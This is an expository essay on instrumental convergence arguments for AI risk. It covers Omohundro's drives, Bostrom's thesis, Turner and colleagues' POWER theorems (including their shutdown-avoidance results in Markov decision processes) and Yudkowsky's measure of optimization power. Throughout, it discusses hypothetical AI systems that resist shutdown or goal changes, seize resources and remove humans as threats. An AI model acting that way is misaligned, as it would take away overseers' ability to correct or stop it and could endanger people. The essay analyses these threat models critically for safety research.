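# Power gain and the realized pursuit of alien goals in instrumental convergence arguments

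## The instrumental convergence argument and the question it leaves open

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a step towards something else. The idea matters in the study of advanced artificial intelligence because it seems to let researchers make predictions about a machine whose final goals nobody knows. Several researchers have used it to argue that a capable enough AI system would try to stay switched on, gather resources and gain control over its surroundings, possibly with catastrophic results for humanity.

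The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions an everyday case, filing a tax return, in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. A novelist and a mountaineer may have entirely different goals, but both have a reason to file, even if neither enjoys it, because trouble with the tax authority would get in their way. Someone who knew nothing of their goals could still guess with fair confidence that both would file.

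### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) applied this kind of reasoning to a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so if the robot can foresee that someone is about to unplug it, stopping that person serves its goal, even if its designers gave it no fear of death. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and held that they will be present in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) added that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

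The other drives follow from the same reasoning. A better search algorithm improves every later game, so a system that can rewrite its own software has reason to do so. It also has reason to keep its goal unchanged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist because the change would lead to a future with less chess, which is worse by the standard of its present goal. More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The goal itself gives the robot no reason to avoid stealing or killing to get these resources.

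One drive is toward consistent preferences. Omohundro's example in the lecture is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ending up any better off by their own preferences. A system that can inspect its own design has reason to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro used a theorem from microeconomics to argue that a system which removes them all behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. That is, it behaves as if it assigns a number to each outcome, weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest total.

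Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes that a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, escape the argument, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. The verbs also differ from those in the lecture, which consists largely of predictions, such as that the robot *will* resist and *will* steal. The later piece presents each drive as advice: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you *should* try to get them. It is a short popular post, so the change of verb may mean little in itself. But saying that an agent should seek resources is different from predicting that it will, since an agent may not follow good advice.

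### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom named instrumental convergence and gave it its usual formulation. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer a machine's aims from its intelligence, and a superintelligence might in principle care only about counting grains of sand. Convergent instrumental goals still offer one way to predict something about such a machine.

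In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom first claims that several things are useful to an agent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. He then uses the words "implying that" to infer a claim about behaviour, that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

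Taxes illustrate the difference between the two claims. Many people who would be better off filing miss the deadline because they forget, misjudge the penalty, or have something more urgent to do. Hardly anyone who does file devotes a lifetime to the tax code. So whether a means would help an agent is a separate question from whether the agent will adopt it, and from how far the agent will go with it. Philosophers have since given the claims about each separate names.

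Bostrom connects usefulness to behaviour through intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize what would serve its goals and to act accordingly. He therefore concentrates on superintelligent agents, whose reasoning far exceeds any human's.

Even there he attaches conditions. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may have little use for more intelligence. An agent may do better not to pursue resources if it has no easy way to gather them or faces rivals as strong as itself. His strongest claims concern a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals, for which further expansion keeps getting easier. If acquiring more resources had no relevant drawback, he argues, even an agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring them without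 limit, to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

The paper ends with an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom notes that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. The agent might cooperate with people, but only until it expected to calculate more digits in a world without them.

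### States, rewards and policies

Proving anything about arguments like these requires a model in which words such as "goal" and "useful" have exact meanings. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for every combination of state and action.

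Their running example has eight states and involves no chance, so that each action leads to one definite place. With plain names in place of their symbols, the possible moves are these:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Off, left passage or right passage |
| Off | Off only |
| Left passage | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 (stay) or L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| Right passage | R1 or R2 |
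| R1 | R1 (stay) or R2 |
| R2 | R2 (stay) or R1 |

Off is a terminal state, meaning no action leads out of it. Models of this kind often represent a system's shutdown this way. The left and right sides differ only in that the agent can settle in either room on the right but only in L1 on the left.

So far the environment contains no goal. A reward function supplies one by giving each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A policy is a rule for acting that picks an action for each state. To compare policies one adds up the reward that each of them brings in over time, and here the discount rate comes in, a number between 0 and 1 written γ. It sets how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total under the reward function R is

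R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When chance is involved, this sum is averaged over the possible paths. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible total for a given reward function and discount rate. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and some have many. For example, if all states have the same reward, every policy is optimal.

Suppose that R1 gives a reward of 1, all other states give 0, and γ is ½. From Start, the best course is to go right, enter R1 on the second step and stay there, for a total of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. An agent already in R1 could collect 2, and an agent in Off could collect nothing. Turner and colleagues call these totals optimal values. A plainer name is attainable value, meaning the most reward an agent could collect from a state for a given goal.

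If the reward of 1 is at Off instead of R1, the best course from Start is to go straight to Off, for a total of 1. This is a simple example of Omohundro's perverse goal, and it shows that whether a state is worth reaching or avoiding depends on the reward function.

The discount rate can also change which course is best. Suppose the left passage has a reward of 1, which the agent can collect only once because it cannot go back, and R1 has a reward of 0.4, which the agent can collect on every step it stays there. With γ at 0.5, going left earns 0.5 and going right earns 0.2. With γ at 0.9, going left earns 0.9 and going right earns 3.24. As γ approaches 1, where the agent ends up matters more relative to what it passes on the way. In the limit, only the long-run average reward per step matters.

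Attainable value is what an agent could collect, and the agent may well collect less. If the goal is to be in R1, an agent that goes left from Start and settles in L1 gets nothing, though it could have got ½. By definition, an agent with an optimal policy cannot fall short in this way. Turner and colleagues adopted optimal policies as a reasonable formal version of "highly intelligent agents". In their model, optimality therefore plays the role that intelligence plays in Bostrom's thesis, ensuring that the agent does whatever best serves its goal. They proved that most reward functions in the model, in an exact sense of "most", favour going right over going left, where fewer options remain open.

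### Gaining power and reaching a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom put little emphasis on the word "power". Later researchers emphasized it because so many of the items on the two lists make an agent able to do more. An agent that no longer exists can achieve nothing, for example, and one with more resources or information can usually achieve more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies two premises that the argument for catastrophe needs in addition to the claim that agents with most possible goals tend to pursue power. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained this tendency out of it. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would pose a catastrophic risk to humanity.

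Tarsney gives several reasons why someone might believe the claim about catastrophic risk. An agent that gains power might leave humanity without control over its own future, and one might regard that loss, usually called disempowerment, as a catastrophe in its own right. The agent might also use its power to achieve final goals that are terrible for people, such as Tarsney's example of converting all matter in the solar system into paperclips. Finally, the agent might wipe people out or enslave them in the process of gaining power, if that were the best way to secure its position.

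Bostrom's pi-calculating machine combines things that these accounts separate. It acquires resources and removes threats, and could then accomplish a great deal, whatever its goal. That is a gain in power in Turner and colleagues' sense, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure by averaging attainable value over many reward functions. The machine also uses its resources to compute digits of pi. This is realized optimization, because it steers the world to outcomes that rank highly under one particular goal. The goal is also alien, because the outcomes that rank highest under it are very bad by human standards.

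Does the argument for catastrophe need an agent that becomes able to achieve many things, an agent that actually achieves something humans would reject, or both? The answer matters because evidence that AI systems tend to gain power may not be evidence that they will bring about the outcome an alien goal ranks highest.

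## Power as value attainable across many goals

Turner and colleagues take their idea of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, from a 2019 book by Faridun Sattarov on power and technology. On this dispositional view, someone can have power without using it. A large bank balance gives its owner power even while the money is unspent, because it would help with many different goals. A person in handcuffs has little power because most goals have become harder to pursue.

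Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, came to the subject from earlier work on stopping machines from breaking things. On the podcast AXRP, he described a method that gives an agent an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve other, randomly generated goals. In one test, the agent could shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer route around it. Random goals have no connection with what people care about, so it was unclear why preserving the agent's ability to achieve them should protect anything else. Turner suspected that abilities tend to be gained or lost together, since an agent that dies loses all of them. He wrote the paper on power to find a formal explanation.

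### From attainable value to POWER

Attainable value is defined for a single goal, so Turner and colleagues average it over a distribution of reward functions, weighting each function by its probability. In their main example, each state's reward is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely.

The plain average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent then adds up more and more future rewards at nearly full weight. The measure they call POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word, corrects both. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

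POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the attainable value at s under the reward function R, and the average is over the chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards from the next step onwards. Their weights, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

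In the eight-state example, an agent in Off has no choices left, so it collects Off's reward on every later step. That reward averages ½ when rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in R1 can stay there or move to R2 and stay, so it can collect the higher of the two rewards on every later step. The higher of two such draws averages ⅔.

An agent at L1 stays there if L1 has a higher reward than L2. If L2's is higher, the agent can go there but must return on the next step, because L2 leads only to L1. Either way, it gets the higher of the two rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and L1's reward on the steps between. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), which gives L1's formula in the table.

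| State | What the agent can secure on later steps | POWER | At γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off's reward | ½ | 0.50 |
| L1 | The higher of L1 and L2 on odd steps, L1 on even steps | (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| R1 | The higher of R1 and R2 on every step | ⅔ | 0.67 |

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to a state with at least as much POWER, averaged over the possible next states when the outcome is random. The left passage has the same POWER as L1, and the right passage has the same POWER as R1. So at γ = 0.5, an agent at Start reaches a state with a POWER of 0.67 by going right, 0.61 by going left and 0.50 by going to Off.

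An agent has the most POWER possible in a state from which it can reach any state in one step and stay there. With eight states and rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that maximum is 8/9. Moves that an agent can easily undo make little difference to its POWER if it is farsighted. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

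Empowerment is an older measure from information theory. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary and that counting endpoints misses part of what an agent controls. They compare two small worlds that have equal empowerment for any number of steps. In the first, but not the second, the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. When rewards are drawn independently, POWER is higher in the first world.

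### What "most reward functions" means

The numbers in the table hold for uniform rewards. If the reward is certain to be 1 at Off and 0 everywhere else, Off has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. So R1 doesn't have more POWER than Off under every distribution. According to the theorems, such comparisons hold only for most distributions or most reward functions.

"Most" refers to a count within an orbit, the family of reward functions produced by reassigning one reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. If the original function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others, its orbit has eight members, one for each place the 1 could be. From Start, at γ = 0.5, going left is better for the three members with the 1 at the left passage, L1, or L2, and going right is better for the three with the 1 at the right passage, R1, or R2. If the 1 is at Off, neither is optimal.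 If it is at Start, both are equally good, since the agent can't go back.

If two states each have a reward of 1, there are 28 ways to choose those states. In nine of these cases, right is optimal and left is not, and in six, left is optimal and right is not. In the other 13, both or neither is optimal. Right's advantage comes from the three cases that have one reward at L2 and the other on the right-hand side. An agent can collect L2's reward only on every other step, so going right is worth more.

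Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as the opposite inequality does. Right satisfies this condition even in the orbit with the three-three tie, because the condition allows ties.

The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, since one can reassign their rewards among states too. The uniform distribution treats all states alike, so reassignment leaves it unchanged and it is the only member of its orbit. A comparison that holds for most distributions must therefore hold for the uniform one. A distribution can also put all its probability on a single reward function, so the results don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

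Each member of an orbit counts once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some members more likely than others. They reply that members which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. This engineering judgement is plausible, but their proofs don't address it.

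### States and actions that leave more options

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states by comparing the agent's options there. Each option is a visit distribution, which lists the discounted time the agent would spend in each state if it followed a given policy from its starting state. Some options never matter. For example, alternating forever between R1 and R2 is never better than settling in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if it is strictly better than all the others for some reward function and discount rate.

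The proposition applies when some way of swapping states in pairs turns every non-dominated option at one state into an option at a second state. The second state then has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions, at every discount rate. If the second state also has a non-dominated option that is not one of these copies, the reverse claim is false for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

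L1 and R1 satisfy the condition if one swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 becomes alternating between R1 and R2. From R1, one can also move to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

The proof starts with a distribution under which L1 has more POWER than R1, and swaps the rewards of corresponding states. R1 now has at least as much POWER as L1 had before, because it has copies of all L1's useful options with the same rewards attached. L1 now has at most as much as R1 had before, so R1 has more POWER than L1 under the swapped distribution. The swap matches each distribution that favours L1 with a different one that favours R1, so at least as many distributions favour R1 as favour L1.

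A similar swap shows that Off has less POWER than L1 for most distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three states in the order Off, L1, R1, because the distributions that put Off below L1 don't have to be the same ones that put L1 below R1.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions rather than states and has two conclusions. Both require that the options following one action (going right) contain a copy of the options following another (going left). The first conclusion is that going right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, if the agent can't return to its original position after going left. The second is that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left for most distributions, if the agent can reach the places on either side only by immediately going left or right, or by an action with the same effect as one of these.

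Start meets all these conditions. The swap now exchanges the two passages as well as the rooms, and whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better, the swapped one makes going right strictly better. The reverse claims fail because going right offers an additional useful option, settling in R2. In this exact sense, most reward functions favour going right. Turner and colleagues suggest that, by the same reasoning, an optimal robot would avoid immediately breaking a vase in a room it has to cross, since breaking it would strictly reduce the robot's options.

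The proposition applies at every discount rate, but few environments have the symmetry it requires. It can't even compare Off with going right in the eight-state example, because the agent reaches Off in one step and needs two to reach a room on the right where it can settle. No exchange of states turns a one-step route into a two-step route, so an argument about shutdown needs something else.

### The long run and shutdown

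When γ equals 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so the length of the route has no effect. That average depends on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, which the paper calls a recurrent state distribution. A plainer name is "long-run destination". From Start, an agent can end up permanently in Off, L1, R1 or R2. It can also alternate forever between L1 and L2, or between R1 and R2, though alternating between R1 and R2 is again never strictly best.

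Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run destinations and requires one to contain a copy of the other under a swap of states. The remaining useful destinations must share no states with those in either set, though they may share states with one another. For most distributions, the set containing the copy is then at least as likely to contain an optimal destination. If that set has another useful destination outside the copy, the reverse claim fails.

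The argument again pairs off reward functions. The requirement about shared states allows swapping rewards between the two sets without changing the value of the alternatives. In the choice between Off and the right-hand rooms, swapping the rewards of Off and R1 turns every reward function that makes Off the best place to end up into one that makes R1 the best. The reward functions that make R2 the best are left over. In the orbit whose members each give a reward of 1 to a single state, Off is better than the right-hand rooms under one member, worse under two, and equally good under the others.

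"Most" can be a modest majority. With rewards drawn uniformly and γ equal to 1, a direct calculation for this example shows that going right is best for about 47% of goals, going left for about 29% and going to Off for about 24%.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any single state where an agent can stay. If the agent could instead settle in another state, then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as staying. If there is also a third state where it could settle, the reverse claim fails. The argument swaps the original state with one of the alternatives.

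The argument about shutdown needs one more step, because the corollary concerns where an agent ends up and doesn't imply that the agent will avoid passing through a state. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle there forever, but it may cross that spot on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so it must never enter one if it is to end up somewhere else. If a terminal state represents shutdown, and the agent could settle in at least two other states, then policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

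Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but removing its usual score. In their example, a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, while other directions lead to thousands of long-run destinations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues treat death as a "game over" state that shows the final position, so dying elsewhere leads to a different terminal state. The result therefore concerns immediate death, and an agent might still choose to die later in a position that its reward function ranks higher.

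Turner and colleagues infer from these results that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. In the model, this follows whenever shutdown is a single terminal state and the agent can avoid it and settle elsewhere. Applying the result to a real machine requires reason to think the machine's situation has this structure. They note that irregular chance events can make the required similarity hard to satisfy, and that agents in most real tasks can observe only part of their surroundings.

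The theorem also doesn't establish how strong the tendency is. If an agent could settle in any of a thousand states with independent uniform rewards, any given state would be best only one time in a thousand. The general result guarantees only that the state won't be best more than half the time. Turner and colleagues think that more complex environments probably give stronger incentives to seek power, but they don't settle whether having a million suitable swaps instead of one guarantees a stronger incentive.

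### More POWER and optimal for most goals

Leading to more POWER and being optimal for most reward functions are different properties of an action, but they are easy to confuse because going right has both in the eight-state example. POWER is an average, so it depends on how much reward each goal could yield. Whether an action is optimal for most reward functions depends only on how many goals favor it, not on how much each gains. Suppose that three goals out of ten would gain 10 points from one action and the other seven would gain 1 point from another. The first action has the higher average gain, 3 points against 0.7, but the second is better for most of the goals.

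Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies need not seek POWER, using a small environment in which moving to higher POWER is a detour for most goals. Their results linking optimality to POWER therefore need separate proofs. Two of these results concern forks where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run destinations, and one set contains a copy of the other. When γ equals 1, the action leading to the larger set tends to be optimal (Theorem 6.13) and tends to lead to more POWER (Proposition 6.12). Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

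POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly lower. The paper leaves extending the corresponding claim about optimality to discount rates near 1 for future work. Anyone citing the paper to show that very patient agents avoid shutdown should therefore check which result their argument uses.

### What the measure depends on

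POWER is a property of a state, given a discount rate and a distribution of goals. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to cure a disease have the same POWER in the same state if it is measured with the same discount rate and distribution. One therefore cannot infer an agent's goal from a rise in its POWER. The formula also leaves out effects on other agents, and the claim that seeking POWER would come at their expense is a conjecture in the paper.

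The definition also assumes the agent would act optimally. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, so winning counts towards attainable value, though it would be odd to say the buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one.

A more fundamental dispute is over how to describe the states. A commenter in an online forum discussion with Turner considered an environment whose state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions. No two sequences of actions then lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a tree. If the same number of actions is always available, the tree branches in the same way from every point. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every state then has the same POWER.

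Adding such a log to the eight-state example would remove the difference between Off and R1. The agent in Off could still choose among the same actions, and although they would no longer move it anywhere, each would write a different entry in the log. A reward function defined on the new states could reward each entry differently, so the agent would have as many possible futures in Off as anywhere else. The commenter concluded that something was wrong with the measure, since one can add a log to any environment without changing anything else, and this shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear.

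Turner accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. A reward function that can depend on the log can reward any sequence of actions, by giving 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He argued that, among all such goals, there is no tendency to favour some actions over others. But goals carried over from the original environment depend only on the rest of the world, so if they favoured avoiding shutdown before, they still do. He expected the goals that people might actually give to an agent to have this kind of structure.

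The commenter answered that the log needn't be an artificial addition. A security camera might record everything a robot does, and in a deterministic world whose past can be reconstructed from its present, the current state already contains the history. Turner pointed out that the imagined log keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent is destroyed, whereas a dead agent can't influence a camera's recording, so with a camera the usual reasons for avoiding death apply. The commenter thought the example could be set up to avoid this difference, for instance by shutting the robot in a box. He also argued that goals with short descriptions should get more weight, and that few goals that depend on a log have short descriptions. The two did not reach agreement.

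Both accepted that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and Turner said that one can build a preference for simple goals into the measure. That preserves the definition, but the results then depend on an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have. The theorems hold for any finite environment that meets their conditions, and whether an environment meets them depends partly on how its states are described. When someone applies the theorems to a real machine, the conclusion therefore depends partly on how they divide the world into states.

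## Optimization as reaching outcomes that a goal ranks highly

POWER describes what an agent could achieve, averaged over many goals, whereas realized optimization concerns a single goal and an outcome that has occurred. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a widely discussed way to measure it in his 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. He argues that if you think someone is highly intelligent and you know what they want, you expect things to turn out the way they want, even if you can't foresee how. Their success is more impressive when fewer of the possible outcomes would have pleased them at least as much.

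### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The calculation starts with a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst and allows ties. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, divides by the total number, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

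The result is in bits, and each additional bit means that the agent hit a target half the size.

Suppose a machine controls ten coin flips and its goal is to get as many heads as possible. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences is all heads. A machine that produces it has reached the best 1/1024 of the outcomes, which is 10 bits of optimization.

| Heads achieved | Sequences at least as good | Optimization power |
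|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

Getting one tail in ten coin flips, instead of all heads, lowers the measured optimization by about 3.5 bits, because ten different sequences have exactly nine heads. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable when the fractions become tiny. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

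Unlike POWER, which requires a distribution over many goals, this measure requires one particular ordering and an outcome to score. In the eight-state example, an agent in the right passage already has a POWER of ⅔, but it has no score because it hasn't settled anywhere. If it then settles in R1, and its goal ranks R1 above the other three places where it could have settled, it has reached the best of four outcomes and scores 2 bits. The same behaviour scores 0 if its goal ranks R1 last.

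One can also estimate a score in advance by averaging over an action's possible outcomes. This estimate is a forecast of optimization, and it may be wrong.

### The baseline

Third, the measure requires a baseline, which determines how much each outcome counts. Simple counting gives every outcome the same weight, so the score depends on how one lists the outcomes. If one lists only the number of heads in the ten flips, there are eleven outcomes instead of 1,024, and getting ten heads scores 3.5 bits instead of 10.

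Lengthening the list can also raise the score without making the task harder. Suppose a machine must print a whole number, zero or above, and its goal is to make that number as small as possible. It prints 0. The machine scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, though the solution is equally obvious in both cases.

Yudkowsky's post already contains the basis for a remedy. He interprets the score as a measure of how improbable such a good outcome would be without any optimization. Later versions make this explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or were absent:

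optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Ten fair coins all land heads with a default probability of 1/1024, however one lists the outcomes, so the score is 10 bits. Adding impossible outcomes to the list, such as violations of the laws of physics, doesn't change the score because their default probability is zero.

The default distribution can greatly change a score. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and the only two outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy". Counting outcomes gives the robot 1 bit. But if the chance of the room becoming tidy without the robot was 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits.

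Critics have objected that this makes optimization depend on the observer's ignorance, because someone who understood the robot completely would be certain that it was going to tidy the room and would not find the result improbable. The reply is that the relevant probability is how likely the room would be to end up tidy *without* the robot. Learning more about the robot doesn't change that probability, and becoming surer that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy raises the score.

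It can still be hard to work out what would have happened without the agent. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive, so arriving is not improbable given what you believe. For the baseline, you have to ignore the driver's goal of reaching the airport but keep everything else you know about cars and roads. To do that, you already have to know which part of the situation is the agent.

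Preparing the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once would help establish the baseline, meaning what would happen without the robot. Nobody can rerun the history of the world, so the baseline for a large, unrepeatable outcome remains a matter of judgement.

### From rankings to utilities

An ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, reaching the second-best outcome scores about 0.6 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

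As a result, the measure can favour the worse of two actions. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 (a utility is a number for how good an outcome is). One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best and the worst. The first has a higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the gamble has a higher expected score, about 0.8 bits against 0.6.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that rankings are also awkward to combine over time. If each moment has only a rank, one can identify the worst or median moment but cannot meaningfully add the ranks together. Attainable value is defined by totals over time, so it requires numerical rewards.

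Utilities would supply the missing information, but their scale is arbitrary. Two sets of utilities can have different units and zero points and still describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A good measure of optimization shouldn't depend on which set is used.

One variant measures utilities upwards from the worst outcome. Its score is the negative logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the scale doesn't affect the score, but the score behaves strangely in other ways. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best one scores only 0.14 bits, because that outcome already accounts for ten elevenths of the default expected utility. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises the score to 1.58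 bits.

Another variant assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome using a code designed for those probabilities. The number of bits one action saves over another equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the supposed amount of optimization.

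The trouble may extend to any measure based on utilities. The researchers who compared these variants listed several properties that such a measure should have. It should change smoothly and not depend on the choice of scale. It should be zero when expected utility stays at its default level, and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results. They proved that any measure with all these properties is just expected utility, rescaled so that the default is zero.

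A more informative measure must lack at least one of the properties. One candidate drops the averaging rule and uses the smallest change to the default distribution that would yield at least as much expected utility as the agent's action did. No proposed measure is generally accepted, and according to *Defining optimization*, a page on research in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

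The original measure with a default distribution is enough to answer the narrower question of whether an agent reached an outcome near the top of its goal's ranking.

### How hard the outcome was to reach

Another objection is that the score leaves out difficulty. An agent could have two buttons next to each other, one that brings about the best possible world by its standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly higher.

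Great effort can also produce a low score. Suppose a machine's only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. The default chance of success is about one half, so the machine can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a power plant around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

Yudkowsky regards effort as a separate matter, because a problem that one mind can't solve may be trivial for another. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. How impressive its hundredth win seems depends on whether one counts the programmers' work or the program's.

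A reader challenged this measure with two tasks for a machine that outputs ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores lower, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see that a short program solves it. The first task would be harder for a searcher that could only try random sequences and learn whether each one succeeded.

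Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, also treat difficulty as a question in its own right.

Yudkowsky's answer is reasonable, but it means that the score doesn't measure skill. A person of modest ability who happens to learn the password to a huge bank account may be able to outscore a genius. This limits what one can predict from a score, since the agent with the two buttons might achieve nothing in a world without them. This limitation matters less when the question is whether a catastrophe has occurred, because a catastrophe that was easy to bring about is just as bad for the people in it.

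### Identifying the goal

All these calculations assume that one knows the agent's goal. If one chooses the goal after seeing the outcome, a high score is not evidence of optimization. Suppose the ten coin flips come out as HTTHHTHTTH. This outcome, with five heads, scores only 0.7 bits if the machine's goal is to get heads, but 10 bits if its goal is this exact sequence. Every outcome comes first in some ordering, so someone free to pick the ordering can give any outcome the maximum score.

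Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, asking how one could know that no mind wanted exactly the random-looking sequence produced by thirty coin flips. He answers that attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile if stating the goal and the system's capability makes the whole description of events shorter. Writing out thirty arbitrary flips takes about 30 bits, and so does specifying the goal of producing exactly those flips, so attributing that goal doesn't shorten the description. If all thirty flips are heads, "it wants heads" can be much shorter than the full list.

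Even when a short goal describes an outcome, the goal may not be needed to explain it. A coin with heads on both sides will land heads thirty times in a row because it has no tails. A goal is a better explanation than a mechanism when one can predict the result but not the steps, and when the result stays the same if something disturbs the system along the way. For example, if a friend is driving you to the airport, a closed road would change the turns they take, but you would still expect to arrive.

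When the goal is unknown, an observer must use some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to estimate how capable the system is. Only the predictive success that remains after accounting for both is evidence that there is an optimizer at all.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post added that an outcome can be unlikely by chance and still not be evidence of an optimizer, because it also matters how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

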